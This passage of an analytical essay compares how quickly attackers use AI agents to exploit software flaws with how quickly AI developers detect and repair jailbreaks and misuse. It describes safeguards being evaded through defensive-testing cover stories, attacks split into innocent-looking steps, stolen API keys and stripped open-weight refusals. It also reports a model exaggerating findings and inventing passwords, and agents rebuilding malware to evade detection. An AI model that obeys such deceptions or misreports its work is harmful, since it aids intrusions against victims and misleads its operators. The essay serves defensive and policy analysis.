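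Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes tools from a PaperCut campaign that could work on up to 200 targets at once and retry those where the attack had failed. The security firm thought that AI mainly saved human effort and that the technique itself was not new. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which greater speed does the most harm when it lets the same attackers start more attacks. A skilled person might also have exploited PaperCut in a day or two, but would have struggled to attack 78 organisations in an hour.

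### Attacks with nobody at the controls

A person was still directing the PaperCut campaign, and at one point the agents paused to request permission to continue. Eleven weeks later, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on November 16, described a system that does not request permission.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google called exploit_agent. It combines several AI agents that watch for patches to widely used software, work out what each patch fixes, write an exploit and run it against targets. Google's researchers found it on a server that its operators had left exposed to the internet. The server also held victims' data and other hacking tools, including one for removing rival attackers' software. Comments in the code were in Russian,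 and most of the evidence about victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

"No human in the loop" here means that the operators no longer had to approve or direct each attack. Somebody still set the system up, gave it access to AI models and presumably had some reason for attacking French websites. Even so, this level of autonomy is new. Riley notes that in the previous edition of the report, in September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets.

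It is less clear how well the system worked. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst who worked on the report, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attackers had used AI to automate the whole process, through to unauthorised access to organisations. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to get from a published fix to "an attempted break-in". Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operators had successfully attacked. Given the stolen data, at least some attacks probably succeeded, but the operators could have used other tools on the same server.

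The speed of exploit_agent is also uncertain. Neither Otto nor Riley gives a time from patch to attack. The closest evidence comes from two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, for which patches were released on October 21. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but that most did not work and AI had probably written them. Measuring the time until an exploit becomes available would therefore give a very short time for these flaws, even if attackers had nothing useful.

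Otto and Riley report that the system ran on a mix of frontier models and models the attackers hosted themselves, but they do not name any of the models. AI companies cannot see or cut off models that run on an attacker's own computer.

Autonomous agents are easier to detect than a patient human intruder because they try many things and most of their attempts leave traces. This gives defenders an advantage, at least for now. An attacker who wants to break into hundreds of websites quickly may not care about being detected, but a spy who wants to stay hidden for a year probably would, and so may continue to work more slowly.

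Google's analysts think that exploiting N-days may be a more efficient use of AI for attackers than searching for zero-days, because a patch narrows down where to look. John Hultquist, their chief analyst, told Newsweek that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. But in May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that finding the exploit may have prevented this.

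### Counting every exploited flaw

If AI were making attackers much faster in general, the effect should eventually appear in aggregate data. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses the 495 flaws added to the list in the first half of 2026. It measures time from when a flaw's entry appears in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each flaw an identifier.

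Attackers had exploited 23.43% of these flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. About 200 flaws joined the list within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, so the fastest attacks had not become more common. The number of flaws in the catalogue grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. As a result, newly exploited flaws fell from 2.7% of the number of newly published ones in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026.

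Yet the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which Garrity takes as a sign that attackers are getting faster. Both findings can be true, because the median depends on the middle of the range, not on the quickest attacks. But the median is probably not very stable. If about 200 of the 495 flaws were exploited within 31 days and half within 80, only about 50 were exploited between those dates, or roughly one a day. If flaws are about as sparse from day 80 to day 120, the median would return to 120 if about 40 flaws were exploited after day 120 instead of before it. This calculation is rough because Garrity's two counts do not cover exactly the same flaws, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 40-day fall.

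Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from its own search for flaws. Of these, 126 had become published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those entries. Garrity concludes that people have overhyped the danger and that the impact so far has been "real but modest".

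Garrity's count is a useful corrective, but it covers only what happened to flaws that AI helped defenders find. Anthropic's N-day experiment was about AI writing exploits for known flaws, regardless of who found them or how. Attackers could therefore ignore nearly all the flaws Anthropic discovered and still use AI to exploit every PaperCut system they can reach.

The data also stop in June, before the PaperCut campaign. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. August may be an unusual month, and Google may use a different definition from VulnCheck's. Still, the sharp rise in Google's count is a reason not to be reassured by VulnCheck's falling percentage.

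### Late evidence and the Zero Day Clock

Evidence of an attack often arrives long after the attack, which affects comparisons between recent and older flaws. A flaw that became public in June 2026 could be added to VulnCheck's list for the first half of the year only if evidence of an attack emerged within days or weeks. Garrity therefore marks the recent groups as incomplete and expects them to grow. The evidence also depends on which organizations look for attacks. Seventy-nine sources were first to report at least one of the 495 exploited flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the flaws against its decoy systems, and only 12 of those 61 were on the official list kept by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

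Attackers can appear to be getting faster when they aren't, because the slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit half of each year's flaws one month after publication and the other half after five years. In a 2026 chart that groups flaws by year of publication, the mean time to exploitation would be about two and a half years for flaws from 2018, which have all been exploited, and one month for flaws from 2026, even though attackers' speed hadn't changed.

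The best-known chart of falling exploit times comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website with many prominent supporters in computer security. It shows the average exploit time falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026, and the site predicts that it will reach one minute in 2028. Jericho, a blogger who has worked on vulnerability databases for decades, likes the idea of the project but argues in a piece also titled *Zero Day Clock* that much of the fall is an artifact of the data.

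The site defines time-to-exploit in two ways. On the main page it is the time from a flaw's CVE entry to a confirmed attack, but elsewhere it is the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. The two measures can differ by months. Whether one counts exploits or attacks also matters because an available exploit may not work, as was true of most of the PHP exploits.

The starting date is also unreliable, because a CVE entry may appear long after the flaw became public. Jericho gives the extreme example of a flaw in Sendmail, an email program, that became public in 1983 and has a CVE identifier from 1999. Shorter delays are more likely to mislead. If a company announces a flaw and releases a patch on day 0, attackers strike on day 5 and the CVE entry appears on day 12, the Zero Day Clock records −7 days and counts an ordinary N-day as a zero-day. This may help explain why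 the clock has 320 zero-days for 2024 while VulnDB, the database that Jericho works on, has 89.

Almost nobody systematically recorded attacks on individual flaws in 2018, so the early averages rely on sparse data compiled later. Recent averages use data from companies that look for attacks every day.

Jericho has a commercial interest, since VulnDB competes with the free data behind the clock, and concedes that the extent of the error is almost impossible to prove without the site's raw data. But anyone can check the two definitions, and they are enough to make a forecast of one minute meaningless. Attackers may still be speeding up. Jericho thinks AI could be what really changes exploit times, because some powerful exploits used to take specialists weeks to write. The N-day experiment and the PaperCut timeline are better evidence for that than any long-run average, because in both cases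 somebody recorded when the work began.

### What exploit times mean for an AI company

All of these figures time a race between attackers and software users, which starts when a flaw becomes public, or earlier for a zero-day, and ends for each user when they install a patch. An AI company's correction time can change independently of this race. For example, exploit times could fall to an hour while AI companies became quicker at catching misuse. The figures also don't show how many attacks would have happened if nobody had released the models, which we would need to know to blame the attacks on iterative deployment.

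They do suggest how quickly an AI company would have to act to stop an attack under way. Suppose the PaperCut attacker had jailbroken a model that ran on its developer's own servers. To prevent every break-in, the developer would have had to notice and cut off the agents within four hours of the first download. Cutting them off within 17 hours could still have prevented the mass attack. After 49 hours, the attack was over. A cut-off between four and 49 hours might have only partly worked, since an attacker with a finished exploit can keep using it without the model. But the agents repaired a fault in their own tools during the mass attack, so losing them would probably have slowed the attacker down.

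A fix on the third day could still have protected the victims of the next campaign if the attacker had no equally good model to switch to. In the actual campaign, the agents used OpenAI's Codex, a program for running coding agents, but they ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Closing every jailbreak in OpenAI's own models that week would therefore not have helped the 395 organisations.

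## How fast a released model's safeguards are broken and repaired

An attacker who uses a model on its developer's servers has to get past the developer's safeguards. This leads to a different race from the one over software flaws. People look for jailbreaks, and the developer tries to block each one before attackers do much harm with it.

### What classifiers block, and why they block too much

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use. They differ in their safeguards, above all the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later version, Fable 5.1, explains how these work. A detector reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request, and flags anything that seems related to hacking. A separate language model then reads the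 flagged exchange, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block it. On most products, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests while blocking 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it catches 99 harmful ones, misses one and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones.

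Anthropic deliberately accepts more false alarms than it needs to, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin." A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block malware, data theft, exploit development and penetration testing (authorized break-ins that check a system's security). Security professionals do the last two every day, and their work differs from an attack only in who does it and with whose permission. The classifiers also block a large share of lower-risk requests, such as searches for flaws that other models could find.

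The margin also limits how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier unlocks requests that Anthropic blocks only out of caution, and gains very little. A narrow jailbreak may unlock more, such as one kind of exploit, but an attacker who wants an agent to run a whole operation still needs another way to move through the network and copy out the data. A universal jailbreak unlocks all of these steps.

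These safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that with the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of defensive tasks that involve writing a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. With the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

### How long experts need to break the safeguards

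The best series of measurements comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The report compares two leading models that came out six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons in the earlier model, and more than seven hours to find one for the later model. Part of the difference is that a publicly known weakness was enough for the earlier model, while the later one required a new technique. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

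Developers achieved this improvement by working on safeguards. It did not come automatically with smarter models, as the institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Progress was also very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team (testers who play attackers), put the time needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute suggests that a subject may be easier to guard if it has few harmless uses. Hacking has many, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

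By May 2026, safeguards against hacking requests took longer to break. The UK AI Security Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is much longer than the earlier 10 minutes, although the tests may have set different standards for success. The time experts need may also become a less useful measure, because in February the institute had introduced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

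These times also depend on how much access the testers have. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. An outsider has none of this access and would probably need longer, and a novice longer still.

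Fable 5 held up better than these results might suggest. SC Media reported that a public jailbreak bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts led to a jailbreak for a specific task. But the attempts averaged about 36 seconds each, so many must have been quick or automated, and the 1,000 hours are hard to compare with seven hours of concentrated expert work. In Anthropic's automated tests, the attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones.

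OpenAI put even more effort into testing Astra. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equal to almost 23 years of work by one AI chip. The search had access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside red-teaming companies, which could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Since OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks, the outside companies' failure to find a serious one is fairly weak evidence that none remain.

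Many attackers can also search at once. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average and 100 people look independently, the first will succeed after about 10 hours on average. If that person posts the technique online, everyone else needs only minutes, as the institute's experts did with the earlier model. How long a popular model's safeguards hold therefore depends on how soon somebody finds and shares a jailbreak, which may be much sooner than a typical attacker working alone would find one.

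### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic denied it was real. Companies and governments had no agreed way to settle such disputes or to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 that same month because of US government restrictions, then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

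The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain** is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

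The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a severe flaw in widely used software, or if the company has no quick way to fix it.

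The technique behind the June suspension was narrow, and by Anthropic's account it only got Fable 5 to do things that weaker public models could also do. It therefore scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to use. A universal jailbreak that let anyone build exploits that no other public model could build would get the highest score for capability gain and a high score for breadth. If it also worked on the first attempt and was already online, it would presumably be rated critical. If only one trusted researcher knew of it, and finding it had taken months of specialist work, it would score zero for discoverability and might be rated lower.

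That lower level could be out of date by the next day if the researcher's notes leak or somebody else finds the same technique. A company that delayed a repair because of a low discoverability score would be relying on the technique staying secret.

Measuring capability gain against other available tools can understate the harm when several models offer the same dangerous capability. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. This rule makes sense for one company deciding what to repair first. But suppose five companies' models can all build the same dangerous exploit after a jailbreak. Each jailbreak would score zero because it adds nothing to what the other four models offer, yet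 attackers would still have five ways to build the exploit. The scale measures how much difference one repair would make, which may be small even when the total harm is large.

By September, Anthropic was using the scale in its own safety documents, and reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out jailbreaks at the level below, which are also supposed to be serious. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it was working with industry partners to define a common rating system. But it tested Astra with its own method, which checks how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and then how much of the model's hacking skill is left. The second check is useful because a jailbreak can make a model less competent, and a model that agrees to write an exploit but can't get it to work poses little threat.

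### How a developer repairs a safeguard

Once engineers have reproduced a jailbreak and worked out why the safeguards missed it, they collect or generate similar examples and retrain a classifier to block them. Before the new classifier goes live, they need to check how much harmless work it blocks.

The government issued its order on Fable 5 on June 12, and by June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. One objection on Willison's blog was that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, so blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic seems to have partly accepted this objection, since Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, which attackers are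 more likely to need because they often lack the source code. Fable 5.1 also raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, so developers can later reduce the false alarms that a hasty repair causes.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether a developer could stop a whole type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. They used a language model to write many variations on each example and trained defences on the results. The best method retrained a classifier that screens incoming requests. After one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15. The weaker result matters because real attackers will change their methods until they find attacks unlike those the classifier was trained on.

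Companies have since built this approach into their routines, and they now try to generate variations on known attacks before attackers do. The safeguards plan that Anthropic published in May 2025 for its most tightly protected models included rapid response, a bounty programme and monitoring of past conversations. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic generated attacks automatically and added them to the classifier's training data, with an emphasis on long tasks by agents. OpenAI tested Astra against previously reported hacking jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks, and none of them produced a working exploit on its benchmark.

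A repair also requires a record of the attack. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the full history of each attack so that its engineers can reproduce it, but criminals will not provide one. The company then depends on stored conversations, and some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps no data. OpenAI has already met this limit in a related system that watches for unauthorized actions by the model itself, where the agreements sometimes prevent a detailed explanation of why a conversation was stopped. Some requests also arrive with nothing to link them to earlier ones, so the system cannot assemble a complete history. An attack split across many such requests would be hard to reconstruct and turn into training examples.

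An agentic attack usually needs many forbidden steps, so even a machine that can try thousands of times will usually be blocked many times before it finishes if a classifier stops 99% of attempts. If an attack has ten such steps and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts, of which the classifier blocks about 990. A company that suspends accounts after a few dozen blocks would usually stop the attack at the first step. OpenAI can suspend accounts, and it also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. These measures make the classifier's misses much less useful to an attacker, unless the attacker has plenty of accounts or needs only a single answer.

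### Is a hosted model easier to repair than ordinary software?

There is a good argument that a hosted model's safeguards are easier to repair safely than ordinary software. A retrained classifier on the company's own servers takes effect for every user at once, so there is no patch gap during which some users remain exposed. Attackers also have no patch to study. The researchers who turned Firefox patches into exploits could compare the old and new code, but someone studying a new classifier can only send it requests and see which ones it blocks.

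But this speeds up only the rollout. Detection, diagnosis and repair can still take as long as they do for ordinary software. Attackers may also find a new jailbreak after each repair, as in the earlier example of a model that was open to them half the time. If an attacker searches around the clock and needs S hours to find each jailbreak, and the company needs R hours to correct it, the model is open to this attacker for a share R/(S + R) of the time:

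| Time to find a jailbreak | Corrected in 1 day | Corrected in 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 77% | 98% |
| 1,000 hours | 2% | 30% |

The institute's experts needed roughly seven hours to find a jailbreak in 2025. Anthropic announced the June repair, which included a review with the government, 18 days after the government's order. The 1,000-hour figure is only illustrative. If a search takes seven hours, even a company that corrects every jailbreak within a day leaves its model open to a working jailbreak most of the time. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore helps more than repairing them faster, at least until the search takes much longer than the repair.

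A software patch can also be more final than a repair to a model's safeguards. Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes that flaw, but retraining a classifier only makes one family of requests less likely to get through, and attackers may find a similar one that still works. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which OpenAI calls "endemic". Trying to block all the similar techniques as well also blocks more harmless work, so a company may have to choose between a narrow repair that attackers can get around and a broad one that its customers dislike.

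The advantage disappears for open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals and turn off its monitors, and that the maker cannot patch copies people have already downloaded. In 2025 the best open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, even a company that repairs every jailbreak immediately can keep a given ability from attackers for less than a year, unless the makers of open models also withhold it.

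## How quickly companies notice misuse by agents, and what they learn

Criminals don't report the jailbreaks they use, so the developer has to distinguish their activity from legitimate customers', then work out what they did and whom they harmed.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that shows the usual order of events, although it involved biology rather than hacking. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on changes to the chikungunya virus that could help it spread and evade the immune system. Because the application mentioned a military research institute, Anthropic's investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Before the end of the month, Anthropic had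 banned the accounts, helped shut down the relay networks that hid the users' locations, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found, but the platform's operator was back within days.

Companies often fail to notice misuse because no single request looks harmful. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictitious people on dating apps, who talked with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary roleplay service, and an investigator could recognise the fraud only by looking at the whole operation. The same is true of an attack that an agent has split into innocent-looking steps.

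Outsiders sometimes notice misuse before the company does. Anthropic began investigating two of the nine influence operations in its report after receiving tips, one from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner and the other from OpenAI. An investigation can also uncover much more than the activity that prompted it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed community of experts in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work and whose operators were hiding their Russian origins.

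If attackers have broken into a network, the AI company also needs to warn the victim, because banning an account does not close a backdoor the attackers have already installed.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example of this process. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company believes that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic published the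 case on November 13.

The operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks for Claude. They claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Claude searched several organisations' networks at once, found flaws, wrote exploits, stole passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the riskier stages, perhaps four to six times per target.

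In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Stealing and sorting a database took Claude another two to six hours and a person five to 20 minutes. An attacker could get through both stages in about three to ten hours, well within the first day of a ten-day investigation. Anthropic was banning accounts throughout the investigation, so the group did not have ten days to act freely.

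Those ten days cover diagnosis and part of the response, but not detection, because Anthropic did not report when the misuse began. It wrote that the group's cover story worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, and that the sustained activity eventually led to detection. Without a start date, nobody outside the company can calculate the correction time for the most famous case of agentic misuse. The harm may also have continued after the bans, since Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams.

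Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, number and pattern of requests. It is not clear what this is a percentage of. In the two examples above, people contributed only about 3–5% of the working time, so the estimate must either include other work, such as building the system, or count something other than hours. Some of that AI work was useless because Claude exaggerated its findings, invented passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

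Several security researchers doubted the report. Kevin Beaumont criticised it for including no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other organisations can search for in their own systems. He also thought that existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools the group had used. His first criticism is serious. Anthropic did not name the victims either, so outsiders could not check how many there were or how much of each attack the AI had carried out. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and its investigators effective. But it volunteered that the tools were mostly standard and that Claude made mistakes, which a company trying only to impress would probably have left out.

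Anthropic also corrected its public summary a day after publication. It had originally written that the attack made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The general account is credible, but the error is a good reason not to rely on any single number in it.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic summarised what the user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then gave the user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

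Because the score is a sum, users can score highly without harming anyone. Someone who builds working malware with Claude gets points for intent and for the model's help, even if nothing shows they used the malware. Guru and colleagues designed the score this way so that dangerous users would stand out early. A rise in scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean more damage.

The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users also seemed to be moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Searching for accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. But most users still wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds used Claude to write malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it to get from one computer to others in the same network (lateral movement). Those 54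 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The rise from 33% to 56% could have happened even if the same attackers kept doing the same things. Suppose 600 low-risk and 300 higher-risk users misuse a model in each half-year. At first the company catches a fifth of each group, or 120 and 60, so a third of the users it catches are higher-risk. Then it gets better at detecting attacks inside networks and catches half of the higher-risk users, or 150, while still catching 120 low-risk users. Now 56% of the users it catches are higher-risk.

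Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They cite the shift towards work inside networks as evidence of a real change, but better detection of such work would produce the same shift. This is a practical concern because Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers in response to the espionage campaign it discovered in September 2025, the midpoint of the study.

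The sample has other biases. It contains only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify, which probably favours busy or careless users. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could affect both which users the company caught and how they scored. One person can also use many accounts. In a later case, a man in Bangladesh who produced fake news with Claude rotated through 29. The study is quite a good description of the misuse that Anthropic caught, but it can't be used to measure how much misuse there was or how fast it was growing.

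Anthropic did learn something about what to look for. The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, yet used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The number of techniques is also a poor indicator of skill, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The espionage group differed in its software, which let Claude carry out one stage after another with little supervision. The catalogue had no entry for such software, and Anthropic has since started developing detectors for it. This is a fair example of premise 2, since it is hard to see how the company could have learned what attackers build around a model without observing real ones.

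### Attacks that take hours and access that lasts for weeks

The report that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and gives more information about speed:

| What the attackers did | Time |
|---|---|
| Went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems | about 3 hours |
| Took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations | about 34 hours |
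| Attacked about 30 AI companies with similar methods | about 4 days |
| Used one stolen AI key to attack further organisations | about 3 weeks |
| Ran a political hacking campaign on stolen AI keys | a month |

A token is data that proves to a system that someone has already logged in. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to leak it, took both the developer token and the login tokens. AI agents did nearly all the work in the 34-hour theft.

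A ten-day investigation is too slow to stop a three-hour attack. In ten days, an attacker with enough stolen tokens could carry out 80 such takeovers one after another. To prevent the first takeover, the developer would need an automatic system that recognises and blocks the attack as it happens, but investigators can still prevent later ones.

During a break-in, attackers stole a key to an AI model, a code that lets a program use the model and bills its use to the key's owner. They misused the key for three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and probing another company, and neither the owner nor Anthropic stopped them during that time. Anthropic did not report when it first noticed anything suspicious, so the misuse may not have taken three weeks to detect.

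Stolen keys weaken account suspension after repeated blocks, the defence that looked strongest in the case of jailbreaks. The suspicious requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, whom a suspension would also cut off. The political hacker in the last row of the table, a French speaker who worked alone, switched between stolen keys and mixed his or her own requests with those of the keys' owners. This person attacked 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Attackers can also find plenty of keys to replace any that are blocked. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

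Faster attacks were not necessarily more severe or more successful. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Even in the more autonomous operations, people chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. The group that attacked 30 AI companies in four days wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it.

### Agents that rebuild malware

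Antivirus programs recognise a lot of malware by its signature, a pattern in the code that matches a known sample. In the past, spies used a tool until defenders found it and wrote a signature for it. The spies then had to spend time and money on a new tool.

A Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents changed, rebuilt and retested the malware until no product detected it. They then put the new version on a temporary server, ready for use. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or with military drones. Some of its malware also blocked security updates on the victim's computer, so a new signature for detecting it might never have arrived.

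The faster the group can rebuild its malware after detection, the more of the time it has a working version. Suppose defenders take seven days to detect each version. If the group takes seven days to build the next one, it has working malware half the time. If its agents take an hour, it has working malware over 99% of the time, and detecting each version in one day instead of seven would only reduce that to 96%. Anthropic did not publish the actual rebuilding times, and wrote that attackers could now outpace defenders "at least in theory".

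Iterative deployment relies on developers learning from attackers, but attackers also learn from being detected. With each detection, they find out which version of their attack has stopped working, and their agents can act on this immediately. Developers usually learn only after people have investigated. If attackers can complete several rounds of learning in the time developers need for one, each fix becomes outdated sooner.

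This is less bleak than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the agents ran on Claude, so the group's attempts to avoid detection took place on Anthropic's own servers, where Anthropic eventually found them. Second, rewriting a program changes its code more easily than its behaviour. Malware that copies saved passwords still has to read them, so a defence that detects this behaviour does not need a new signature for every version.

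But attackers may also use agents against such defences. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, had Claude look for flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intruders. The agents kept working while the operators were away and found several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory.

### What victims can report

Victims can provide evidence that does not depend on an AI company's monitoring. On November 24, 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents. According to the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, every attack it knew of had succeeded. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that NCSC director Florian Schütz gave slightly different figures in a broadcast interview two days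 later, counting five attacks and four break-ins. Three of the attacks were on operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. There were no major outages, and the NCSC did not know who the attackers were.

The true success rate is probably much lower than the four in five reported in the Swiss figures. An organisation that repels an attack may never notice it, or may not realise that an agent was behind it, and has less reason to report it anyway. The figures show that such attacks now succeed against ordinary organisations and some important ones, but not how often.

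The agents got in through weak passwords and known software flaws, and when they met a defence they switched to another known method. The attackers used publicly available tools, and the NCSC found that the number of such agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. The NCSC advised organisations to install critical patches on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Patching that quickly would have protected nearly all the victims of the PaperCut campaign, but not the company that lost control of its cloud systems in three hours, because that attack started with a stolen token.

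An AI developer could learn little from the Swiss notice because it does not name the models behind the agents. The tools it describes are the software around a model, and attackers can often connect the same tool to different models. A developer therefore can't tell from the notice whether its own safeguards failed and need repair.

### Which safeguards changed, and who came back

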